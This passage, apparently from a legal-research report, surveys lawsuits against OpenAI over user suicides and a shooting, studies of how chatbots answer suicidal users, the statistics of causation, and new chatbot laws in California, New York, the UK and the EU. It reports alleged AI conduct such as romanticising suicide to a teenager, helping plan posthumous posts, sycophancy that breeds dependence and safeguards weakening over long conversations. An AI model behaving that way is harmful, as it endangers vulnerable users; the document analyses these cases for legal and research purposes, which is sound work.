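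No ruling on the pleadings and no trial date were known as of early December 2026. That month, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* treated OpenAI's legal responsibility as an open question. No court is known to have decided whether a user's suicide breaks the chain of causation between a chatbot's words and the death.

### Lyons v. OpenAI

A federal ruling in April 2026 did not decide that question either. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. His estate sued OpenAI in federal court (*Lyons v. OpenAI*), and her estate sued in California state court.

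OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss the case because of the state lawsuit, and accused the plaintiffs of improperly shopping for a favourable court. Seeborg refused on 13 April, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He decided only that the state case was not a reason to end the federal one, and did not consider whether ChatGPT had caused either death.

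### The Habib case

On 14 October 2026, the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Tech Justice Law (2026), formerly the Tech Justice Law Project, announced the case along with two others about psychological harm. The claims in the three lawsuits include manslaughter and deliberately encouraging suicide. The lawyers expect all three to join JCCP 5431.

Habib had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. His family alleges that after he mentioned a book about the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT began to act as a philosophy mentor and introduced bleak ideas unprompted. In late March 2026 he allegedly told it about suicidal thoughts and asked whether he should act on them. It allegedly continued the conversation and romanticised the deaths of ancient philosophers. On 22 April, according to the lawsuit,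 it agreed to help him schedule social media posts to appear after his death.

Factual cause could be easier to prove for Habib than for Raine. Habib's lawyers say he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional explanation for his death. They also allege that ChatGPT introduced the dark ideas, whereas a sycophantic chatbot would only have reinforced thoughts he already had. However, having no known illness does not prove that he was well, and the full transcripts may show more clearly whether he or ChatGPT introduced each idea.

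The date of Habib's death also matters for foreseeability. OpenAI had announced parental controls and alerts after the Raine lawsuit, so by April 2026 it knew that families were blaming ChatGPT for teenagers' suicides. This makes it harder to call such a death unexpected, but the family must still show that particular failings contributed to his death.

### Lawsuits by the states

Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's consumer protection law and common law, and wants to hold Altman personally liable. On the day of the Habib filing, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced separate but coordinated lawsuits.

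The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The harms the states cite include promoting suicide, assisting with it and failing to discourage it. They also allege that the company used sycophancy and imitated human emotion to make users dependent, and that it collected children's data without proper consent.

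A state suing over deceptive claims may avoid the hardest causation questions, because it usually has to prove that the claims could mislead consumers, not that they led to a particular death. If a state shows that OpenAI knew ChatGPT was unsafe while advertising it as safe, that evidence could help families prove foreseeability. But a family claiming damages for a suicide would still have to prove that ChatGPT contributed to it.

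### The Florida State University shooting and the duty to warn

OpenAI is also defending a federal lawsuit in Florida over an April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss her case, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October 2026, she replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

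Without a duty of care, a negligence claim fails before the court reaches causation. OpenAI's argument is stronger if the gunman hid his purpose than if he disclosed it. The families in the suicide cases allege that users described their intentions openly, sometimes for months. OpenAI could reply that its software received those messages but no employee read them. A court would then have to decide whether a company knows what its system has recorded or flagged.

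The suicide claims could continue even if the court accepts that OpenAI had no duty to warn anyone, such as a parent or the police. The families in California mainly allege that ChatGPT's own replies made the danger worse, so they can argue that OpenAI had to take reasonable care in designing it.

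## What studies show about chatbots' influence on suicidal users, 2023–2026

To prove factual cause, a family suing over a chatbot's design has to show what a safer chatbot would have written and what the user would then have done. Since 2023, researchers have learned a good deal about how chatbots reply to suicidal users, but much less about how those replies affect users.

The most direct test would give some people a chatbot, withhold it from others and count the deaths. Researchers have measured other things because exposing people to encouragement of suicide would be unethical and, since suicide is rare, even a trial of ordinary use would have to be enormous. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) gives the US suicide rate in 2022 as 14.2 deaths per 100,000 people. At that rate, about one or two deaths would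 be expected in a group of 10,000 people over a year. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the risk would require roughly 165,000 people in each group.

### Tests with a single message

The first studies tested whether ChatGPT could recognise risk. Elyoseph and Levkovich (2023), in *Beyond human expertise*, gave it descriptions of a hypothetical patient and compared its assessments with those of mental health professionals. ChatGPT underestimated the risk of a suicide attempt. When they repeated the exercise with ChatGPT-4, its estimates were similar to the professionals', according to Elbarbary and colleagues. However, assessing a description of a patient is a different task from replying to a patient.

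In a 2025 audit, Ryan McBain and colleagues sent three chatbots 30 questions that a suicidal person might ask, 100 times each. Clinicians had rated how dangerous each question would be to answer. All three chatbots declined the most dangerous questions, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest, but none reliably distinguished between the levels of risk in the middle. Mental health apps did worse in another study that Elbarbary and colleagues review, in which none of 29 commercial chatbots responded adequately to a suicidal crisis.

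*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a 2025 test in which language models replied inappropriately to at least 20 per cent of scenarios on average, compared with 7 per cent for 16 human therapists.

McBain's team put the same 30 questions to five newer models in March 2026. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models directly answered 4.6 per cent of the most dangerous questions in the companies' own apps, and 24.8 per cent through the interfaces that other businesses use to build products on the same models. For the next most dangerous group of questions, the figures were 48.4 per cent in the apps and 80.1 per cent through the interfaces.

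A direct answer can be helpful. When a user asks for advice about suicidal thoughts, giving a crisis line's number counts as a direct answer, while refusing to help doesn't. The gap between the apps and the interfaces is still useful evidence for a family because it suggests a company can add controls that reduce dangerous answers. It also means an expert witness would have to test the product the person used.

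### Long conversations

Tests that use single questions can't detect a weakness that OpenAI acknowledged on 26 August 2025, the day the Raine family sued. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that the company's safeguards work best in short exchanges and that the effects of safety training "may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. A chatbot might give a hotline number when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

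After that admission, OpenAI could hardly call harmful replies in later long conversations unforeseeable. The admission is weaker evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen Adam Raine's death four months earlier, because the company said only that it had learned of the problem "over time". Two months after the admission, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that its latest models were over 95 per cent reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses had improved by a further 50 per cent in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, though that figure does not show how often ChatGPT still failed.

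Outside researchers have tried to find out why long conversations weaken chatbots' responses. In one experiment described by Peart and colleagues, three chatbots intervened appropriately in 87.5 per cent of cases when they received all the user's messages in a single prompt, but in only 50 per cent when they received the same messages over a five-turn conversation. The single prompt also told the chatbots to consider everything the user had said, so the length of the conversation may not explain the whole difference. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test using simulated teenagers, keeps the scenario fixed and varies the user's behaviour, such as how openly the teenager discloses a problem and how they react when the chatbot refuses a request.

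Peart and colleagues designed their own study, completed in November 2026, to isolate the effect of spreading information across a conversation. They wrote a conversation in which a young person asks for help with everyday tasks, such as replying to a friend and working out a budget. They then made nine scenarios by inserting five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse at one of three levels of severity. In the depression scenarios, the user mentions problems such as poor sleep, loss of appetite and avoiding people. The five signs appeared either together in message 21 or one at a time in messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21.

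Two experienced mental health support workers independently decided what response they would expect in each scenario. Their answers ranged from gently suggesting support to putting the user's safety before the task. Where they disagreed, the researchers used the less demanding answer. Another language model classified each chatbot's reply to message 21. The table shows how often the replies met the support workers' standard.

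| Model | All five signs in one message | Signs spread over 21 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 (DeepSeek) | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 26% | 4% |

Many of the failed replies offered some support, but less than the support workers wanted. GPT-5.5 at least suggested support in 71 per cent of the conversations where the signs were spread out. Grok 4.3 did so in 31 per cent, and in 57 per cent it did not acknowledge the user's distress. The support workers hardly changed their expectations when the signs were spread out.

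Anthropic made both the highest-scoring chatbots and the model that classified the replies, but one of the researchers checked 80 replies and agreed closely with the model. A more important limitation is that the researchers tested the chatbots' models without the instructions, filters and memory that a consumer app adds. They also scored only one reply per conversation, so the results do not show whether replies got worse as a conversation went on. No user in the script mentioned suicide, whereas most of the families suing OpenAI allege that their relatives talked about it openly.

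All these audits examine the chatbot's replies. In a review of such studies, *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm*, Kelly, Franz and colleagues (2026) call for research on how those replies affect people's health in the short and long term.

### Reports of benefit and randomised trials

In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app, 3 per cent (about 30 people) reported that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts, according to Elbarbary and colleagues. In a late 2025 UK poll cited by Peart and colleagues, 20 per cent of people who had used chatbots for their mental health said a chatbot had helped them avoid a potential crisis, while 9 per cent said one had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide.

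These answers, like a grieving family's, are opinions about what would otherwise have happened. Surveys also leave out anyone who died, so they would miss the worst outcomes even if every answer were accurate. Still, the answers are a reason to doubt that removing chatbots altogether would save lives, and they make it important to ask which replies did harm.

Randomised trials avoid some of these problems by assigning people to groups by chance. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* describes a 2025 trial in which Therabot, a therapy chatbot, reduced symptoms of depression compared with a waiting list. *Safety and User Experience* reports a two-week trial of 160 people that compared two versions of another therapy chatbot, Woebot. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned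 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments alone, and measured depression, anxiety and well-being. None of these trials was large enough to detect a difference in suicides, and a product built for therapy may behave very differently from a general chatbot.

Peart and colleagues ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 American adults that is closer to what the families allege. People assigned a chatbot designed to be sycophantic became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. This supports the claim that sycophancy can make a user rely on a chatbot, although asking it for advice is very different from giving up on other people.

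Evidence about heavy use is harder to interpret. In a four-week study of 981 people, those who used a chatbot more each day reported greater loneliness, but loneliness may have led them to use it more. The same problem affects a January 2026 study, summarised by Harvard Kennedy School, that linked daily AI use with symptoms of depression.

### How many users show signs of suicidal planning

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) reports more than 800 million weekly users, so the estimate amounts to about 1.2 million people a week.

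This count shows that OpenAI knew it had a very large number of at-risk users. It cannot show whether ChatGPT made them worse or better, because it includes no comparison with similar people who did not use it. Some may have become suicidal during their conversations, while others may have turned to ChatGPT because they already were. The count also includes false alarms, which OpenAI says it has to tolerate to detect enough real cases. Multiplying it by 52 would not give a yearly total, since the same person may appear in many weeks.

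In OpenAI's tests, an updated version of GPT-5 gave the desired response in 91 per cent of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 per cent. OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty, so the remaining 9 per cent can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million people received a bad answer.

### Psychiatric records and real conversations

Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed their mental health, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. In six of these cases, the main problem was suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The lead researcher, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, called the findings the tip of the iceberg because staff had not routinely asked patients about chatbots. He also said the study did not prove a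 causal link. A court can learn from a patient's record what a clinician suspected, but it cannot determine from that record how the patient would have fared without the chatbot.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 users whose conversations showed signs of delusion. More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages contained signs of sycophancy. The users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbots often acknowledged the users' feelings, but in a few cases they encouraged self-harm. One user died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

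These figures do not apply to chatbot users in general, because most of the 19 had come forward to report harm and the researchers left out conversations without signs of delusion. News stories are even more selective. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a 2026 review, found that suicidal thoughts and behaviour were the harms the media reported most often, which partly reflects what journalists choose to cover.

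Literary scholars have also studied the conversations quoted in the lawsuits. In *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026) identify a pattern they call affirmative narration. The chatbot takes on a character, such as a loyal friend, gives the user a role in a familiar kind of story, and then approves of whatever the user adds. In the excerpts from the Raine and Shamblin complaints, the scholars find a story about a long struggle that ends in a deserved death.

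Roine and colleagues' analysis suggests how hundreds of agreeable replies could influence someone even if none of them urged suicide. But the researchers do not try to decide whether ChatGPT caused the deaths, and they acknowledge that the families' lawyers chose the excerpts to support their case. The excerpts therefore cannot show how common such replies were or how often ChatGPT disagreed. OpenAI says ChatGPT referred Adam to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times, so excerpts chosen by the company might look quite different.

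### How many users would die if chatbots had no effect

Because ChatGPT has so many users, many of them will die by suicide whether or not it influences them. If 800 million people died at the US rate of 14.2 per 100,000, the number of deaths in a year would be:

800,000,000 × 14.2 ÷ 100,000 = 113,600

That is about 310 a day. Many users live in countries with lower rates, so a worldwide rate may be a better guide. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) puts suicides worldwide at between 720,000 and 800,000 a year, or roughly 9 or 10 per 100,000 people. At that rate, about 70,000 to 80,000 users would die by suicide each year. Both estimates are rough, since ChatGPT's users differ from the general population in age and health.

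Someone who uses ChatGPT every week will normally have used it in the week before their death, whatever the cause. Use shortly before a suicide is therefore not evidence that ChatGPT contributed to it. A few dozen lawsuits also do not show that the suicide rate among users is unusually high.

The calculation does not show that chatbots are harmless either. If they raised users' suicide risk by 5 per cent, more than 5,000 additional users would die each year at the US rate. An increase of that size would be hard to detect in national statistics, which change by similar amounts for other reasons. The US rate rose by 5 per cent between 2020 and 2022, almost entirely before OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

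### The probability of causation

Suppose researchers did manage to compare the suicide rates of people who had and had not been exposed to a chatbot. The first rate divided by the second is the relative risk, or RR. If the groups are otherwise alike, the probability that the exposure caused a particular death among the exposed is:

(RR − 1) ÷ RR

For example, suppose that 10 in every 100,000 unexposed people die, compared with 15 in every 100,000 exposed people, so RR is 1.5. Five of the 15 deaths are additional, so the probability that the exposure caused any given one of the 15 is a third. A family relying on this figure alone would lose, because a civil claim requires a probability above one half. The probability is exactly one half when RR is 2, so the exposure would have to more than double the risk. A probability of 95 per cent would require an RR of 20.

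No known study gives a relative risk (RR) for chatbots and suicide. Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health* notes that there is no reliable estimate of how often AI-related harms occur. Researchers would also have to decide what counts as exposure. The RR might be close to 1 for using a chatbot at all, but much higher for being encouraged to die by one. But people who receive encouragement have usually raised the subject of suicide themselves, so they were already at greater risk, and a simple comparison would wrongly attribute some of that risk to the chatbot.

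The formula can also give too low an answer if chatbots prevent some suicides and cause others. Suppose ten people would have died without chatbots, and chatbots save four of them but cause the deaths of four other people. Ten people still die, so RR is 1 and the formula gives a probability of zero, although chatbots caused four of the ten deaths. A developer could therefore truthfully say that its product had not raised the suicide rate, even if the product had caused a particular user's death.

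### What one conversation can prove

A probability based on a whole group is only a starting point when a court knows more about the person who died. For example, a court does not need a relative risk to decide whether a push caused a fall if a camera recorded both. Chat logs are less conclusive than video because they do not show what the user was thinking, but they may include what the user wrote immediately before and after each reply.

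The strongest chat log evidence of causation would show the user changing direction in response to the chatbot. An undecided user gives a reason to live or says they want to tell someone, and the chatbot argues against it. The user accepts the argument, abandons the plan to get help and acts soon afterwards. This kind of sequence persuaded Judge Moniz in Carter's case. The evidence would be stronger still if the user had pulled back on earlier nights when the chatbot replied differently, because those nights would provide a comparison.

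A log could equally help the developer. It might show that the user had settled on a plan before raising it, ignored every reply, or reacted to bad news that same evening. The log may also be incomplete. Amaurie Lacey reportedly deleted nearly all his chats before he died, according to Roine and colleagues.

Audits can help show what a safer chatbot would have written. An expert could send the user's messages to the same model many times, with and without a particular safeguard, and count the dangerous replies. This works only up to the first reply that differs from the original, since nobody knows how the user would have responded to it.

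Looking for a turning point may also miss a gradual effect. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 paper, argues that risk in chatbot use usually builds over days or weeks and rarely appears at a single tipping point. If so, a family may have to show how the user's sleep, friendships and messages changed over months, as prosecutors tried to do in Inyoung You's case. Such evidence can still prove causation, but other explanations are harder to rule out.

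### Poor prediction and foreseeability

Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* argues that the lawsuits assume more knowledge of suicide than anyone has. It cites a review which found that about half of people who died by suicide had denied suicidal intent in the week or month before. Clinicians often misjudge risk even in patients they know. Peart and colleagues cite figures on 1,538 people who died within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88 per cent of them to be at low or no immediate risk when they last saw them.

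This is a fair reason not to assume, when judging factual cause, that a user would have lived. But in one of Techdirt's own examples, a woman who suddenly decided to end her life survived because something interrupted her attempt. If a crisis can arrive and pass that quickly, what someone reads during it may matter a great deal.

The argument is weaker as a defence on foreseeability, because a danger can be foreseeable even when a particular death can't be predicted. At the US rate, about 2,200 of ChatGPT's weekly users would die by suicide in an average week. Even if all of them were among the 1.2 million whose conversations show signs of planning, fewer than one in 500 of that group would die that week, so predicting a death each time would nearly always be wrong. But the legal test is only whether a reasonable person would have expected this kind of harm. A crash is a plainly foreseeable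 result of running a red light, even though most drivers who do it hit nobody.

When a user announces a plan to die, the danger is obvious, even if death may be unlikely on any given day. The users in the script by Peart and colleagues showed signs of distress but announced no such plan. In a case like theirs, a court would have to decide whether a reasonable developer should have built a chatbot that could recognize the danger from those signs combined.

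## Laws that set duties for chatbot developers, 2025–2026

In an ordinary negligence case, a jury decides after the death what a reasonable developer should have done. A statute can settle that question in advance. Suppose a building code requires a railing on every balcony, and a guest falls from a balcony without one. The guest has to show only that the railing was missing and would probably have prevented the fall, not what a careful owner would have done.

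A statute can also weaken the argument that suicide is a superseding cause. A court could apply the reasoning in *Reeves*, which concerned the duty to protect a prisoner, to a statutory duty to protect suicidal users.

The family must still prove that the developer's compliance with the statute would have made a difference, and how hard that is depends on what the statute required. If it required the developer only to provide a crisis line's number, the family must show that the user would probably have called it or otherwise changed course. If it required the developer to prevent encouragement, the family can ask what would have happened without the encouragement, which is closer to what they allege.

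### California's SB 243

Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) on 13 October 2025. Most of it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *California companion chatbot bill*. The law applies to "companion chatbots", defined as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, video game characters that cannot discuss mental health or topics unrelated to the game, and simple voice assistants.

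Character.AI clearly fits the definition. ChatGPT probably does too, because the test is what a chatbot can do, and the exclusion for work tools covers only bots with no other use.

The main duty protects adults as well as children. An operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot available to users in California, may not let it engage with anyone without maintaining a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish its details online.

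This wording leaves open whether an operator's protocol has to work. If a chatbot gives the referral and then encourages suicide an hour later, the family will say that the operator had no real protocol for preventing such content. The operator will answer that it had a protocol, which failed on this occasion. The statute does not specify a failure rate that would count as a breach.

An operator that knows a user is a minor must also tell them that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they use. The office will publish the data, which will not include what users did after a referral.

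Anyone who suffers an injury "as a result of" a violation of the statute can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. Because of the fixed sum, a claimant does not have to put a value on a small injury, but they still have to prove that the violation caused it. The statute does not mention wrongful death, but it preserves duties and remedies under other laws, so a bereaved family could use a breach to support an ordinary negligence claim through the presumption of negligence per se.

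Adam Raine and the four people whose families sued in November 2025 died before SB 243 took effect. Mathias Habib died after it took effect, but he was from Lebanon, and the statute does not specify whether a California company owes these duties to users outside the state.

### Adam's Law

On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed a second statute, SB 1119, named after Adam Raine. He had vetoed a stricter bill on children's chatbots the year before because he thought it might lead to a complete ban on minors using them. The new bill had much wider support, passing the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate. OpenAI also backed it (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

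Its main duties begin on 1 July 2027 and apply to operators that allow users under 18. The full text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires them to take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from doing any of the following with a child:

- encouraging self-harm or suicidal ideation
- discouraging the child from telling a professional or a suitable adult about a health or safety concern
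- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- using excessive praise or flattery
- encouraging the child to hide their use of the chatbot

Several of these match what the Raines allege about ChatGPT's replies to Adam. The item on flattery also makes sycophancy towards children a legal problem in itself. A family could rely on these duties without persuading a jury that sycophancy is a design defect.

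The statute also deals with long conversations. By default, a child may use a chatbot for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot may not carry material from old conversations into new ones. Only a parent can change these settings. For users aged 16 and 17, the memory feature must also have controls that stop it from weakening the safety measures.

If the operator determines that a child poses a credible and imminent threat to their own life, the statute requires it to do one of two things. It must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless that would put the child at risk of serious harm, or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Lecher reports that the operator will have to alert the parents, but an operator that chooses the crisis line need not tell them at that point. It must try to notify them if it learns that the child has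 died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

In that situation, the operator must also keep any record that indicates self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years. This may be one of the most useful provisions for proving causation, but it cannot recover chats that were already gone when the operator learned of the death.

A child who suffers actual harm from a breach of the main safety duties can sue for damages, and a parent can sue on the child's behalf. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the violation injured anyone.

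SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's extra duties towards known minors. It sets no date for the deletion, and California statutes normally take effect on 1 January, so those duties appear to lapse six months before most of their replacements begin. The suicide protocol for all users continues.

### New York's companion law

New York's statute on AI companions has been in force since 5 November 2025. Under the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), an operator may not provide an AI companion without a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation or self-harm expressed by a user. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service. At the start of an interaction and every three hours after that, the operator must also tell users of any age that they are not communicating with a human, according to the New York Legislature's *Notifications*.

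The New York wording focuses on recognising and responding to what the user says, whereas SB 243 focuses on what the chatbot produces. A chatbot's failure to recognise an obvious statement of intent would be easier to challenge in New York. The Californian wording better fits a chatbot that made a correct referral but then encouraged the user, though a New York family could argue that encouraging a suicidal thought does not address it.

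New York's attorney general enforces the state's AI companion law and can seek up to $15,000 a day in penalties, according to Mitrani in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. A family would probably have to bring an ordinary claim and use a breach of the law as evidence that the developer was careless.

### AB 316 and the autonomous machine

Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, added by AB 316, has also barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". That defence could have applied to nearly every chatbot case. In a letter supporting the bill, the University of San Diego (2025) argued that the defence would leave injured people with no remedy, because they cannot sue the AI itself.

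OpenAI therefore cannot avoid liability in California by arguing that ChatGPT's reply was an independent intervening act, a defence that commentators on the Law Commission's paper had identified as possible. But AB 316 creates no new duty, and it expressly allows evidence about causation and foreseeability. According to a summary by AGORA, an archive of AI laws, defendants can also point to the fault of other people. A developer can still argue that the user would have died anyway, that the suicide was a superseding cause, or that the user misused the product.

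The boundary is least clear for foreseeability. A developer might argue that nobody could have predicted the particular reply, which is close to arguing that the AI acted on its own. The better reading is probably that a developer may dispute whether this kind of harm was foreseeable, but cannot defend itself by showing that no employee foresaw the exact words.

### The gap in Britain's Online Safety Act

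The UK has given ministers the power to close the gap that leaves some chatbots outside the Online Safety Act 2023, but they had not used it by early December 2026.

The Act imposes safety duties mainly on search services and services where users share content with each other. In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026), ministers acknowledged that these duties apply unevenly to AI. A chatbot that searches the web may be covered, but one that answers only from its underlying model and has no way of sharing content is not, even though a suicidal user could receive the same reply from both.

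Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since April, lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act's duties to AI services by regulation. Ministers must report their progress to Parliament by 31 December 2026 unless they publish draft regulations first. No draft was known to have been published by early December. On 16 November, the minister responsible still described the Online Safety Act as covering user-to-user and search services in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026).

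The new power is also limited to illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI for certain serious offences. Encouraging suicide is illegal only if someone intends to encourage it, so the regulations will need to specify whose intention counts when a model wrote the text. Otherwise, a sycophantic reply might fall outside the duties because nobody intended it to encourage suicide.

In March 2026 the House of Lords voted to go further and make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, but the government preferred regulation, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* describes new AI offences in the final Act that cover tools for generating intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

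Companies have also been easier to prosecute since 29 June 2026, because a company now commits any offence that one of its senior managers commits while acting within their authority. To convict a company of encouraging suicide, prosecutors would still need to show that a senior manager intended it.

### The European Union

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort a person's behaviour. The ban applies if the person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made and this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Article 5 also prohibits exploiting someone's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

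Under the rule on manipulation, a regulator must show that the technique changed the person's decision, which is a form of factual causation. The rule on vulnerability does not require this, though the system must still distort the person's behaviour. Likely harm is enough under either rule, so a regulator need not prove that a chatbot caused a particular death. According to the Act's preamble, the provider need not have intended the harm. Ordinary sycophancy is still a doubtful case, because a developer would deny that a side effect of training is a purposeful technique.

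Those fines do not compensate families. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people claim damages for harm caused by AI, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have let courts presume that a developer's fault led to the AI's output, but claimants would still have had to prove that the output led to the harm, which is usually the harder step in a suicide case.

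The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, through national laws that each member state has to pass. It expressly treats software as a product, which avoids the dispute in the OpenAI cases over whether software is a product or a service. It covers harms including death, physical injury and medically recognised damage to psychological health, so a user who survived with a diagnosed illness could claim, but distress alone would not be enough.

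The claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court must presume causation if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. It must also presume causation if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a link is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

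A bereaved family might argue that suicide is the typical result of a chatbot without working suicide safeguards. The developer would reply that most users who receive a bad answer do not die, and that the difficulty lies in knowing what the dead person was thinking, not in technical complexity. It could also cite the directive's preamble, which says that information is not a product. A court might then have to separate the chatbot's design from its words, as Judge Conway tried to do in *Garcia*. National courts will also have to decide whether a voluntary suicide breaks the chain of causation, because the directive does not settle the question.

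### Objections to the new duties

The California Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups opposed SB 1119, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Deciding what triggers the duty is difficult under all three American statutes. The young people in Peart and colleagues' scripts showed serious distress without mentioning suicide, so they might never have qualified for a referral under SB 243 or New York's law. Legislators could broaden the trigger, but developers would then find it harder to know when they had complied.

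SB 1119's strongest emergency duty begins only when "the operator determines" that a threat is credible and imminent, so a company that looks less carefully will trigger the duty less often. SB 243 had a similar weakness because it protected only users whom the operator knew to be minors. SB 1119 corrects that by requiring operators to establish users' ages or apply most of the protections to everyone, but it has no equivalent rule for recognising danger.

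Clearer triggers would not prevent false alarms. If a filter wrongly flagged one in every thousand of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, 800,000 people would see a crisis message they did not need. A single unnecessary message does little harm, and SB 1119 reserves stronger action for imminent threats. False alarms are a more serious problem if users learn to ignore the messages or to avoid saying anything that triggers them.

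Teenagers may also hide their thoughts if they expect their parents to find out. The California Court of Appeal raised a similar concern in *Bellah* about psychiatric patients. The option to notify a crisis line instead of a parent partly addresses this concern, as does the exception for children whom notification would endanger. The operator must still check ages and monitor conversations, and it may have to keep a child's most private messages for years. That loss of privacy is easier to justify for a child in immediate danger than for the many others whose messages the software will also scan.

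In the United States, a legal challenge would probably rest mainly on free speech. Limits on praise or emotional support restrict more speech than the ban on encouraging suicide that Minnesota's highest court struck down in *Melchert-Dinkel*. California can reply that it regulates a commercial product used by children, and that it requires reasonable precautions without punishing anyone for expressing an opinion. The outcome may depend on whether a chatbot's output is speech, which Conway left undecided. Notices and crisis referrals would probably be easier to defend than the rule against flattery. SB 1119 provides that if a court strikes down one part of the statute, the rest remains in force.

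Australia's lower house has passed an amendment to the Digital Duty of Care Bill. Under it, online services would have to shield children from chatbots built to imitate emotional closeness and make users dependent, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. Critics quoted in TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’* call the plan "Orwellian" censorship, although the amendment would not stop children from using chatbots.

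## How each legal test would treat a chatbot's encouragement today

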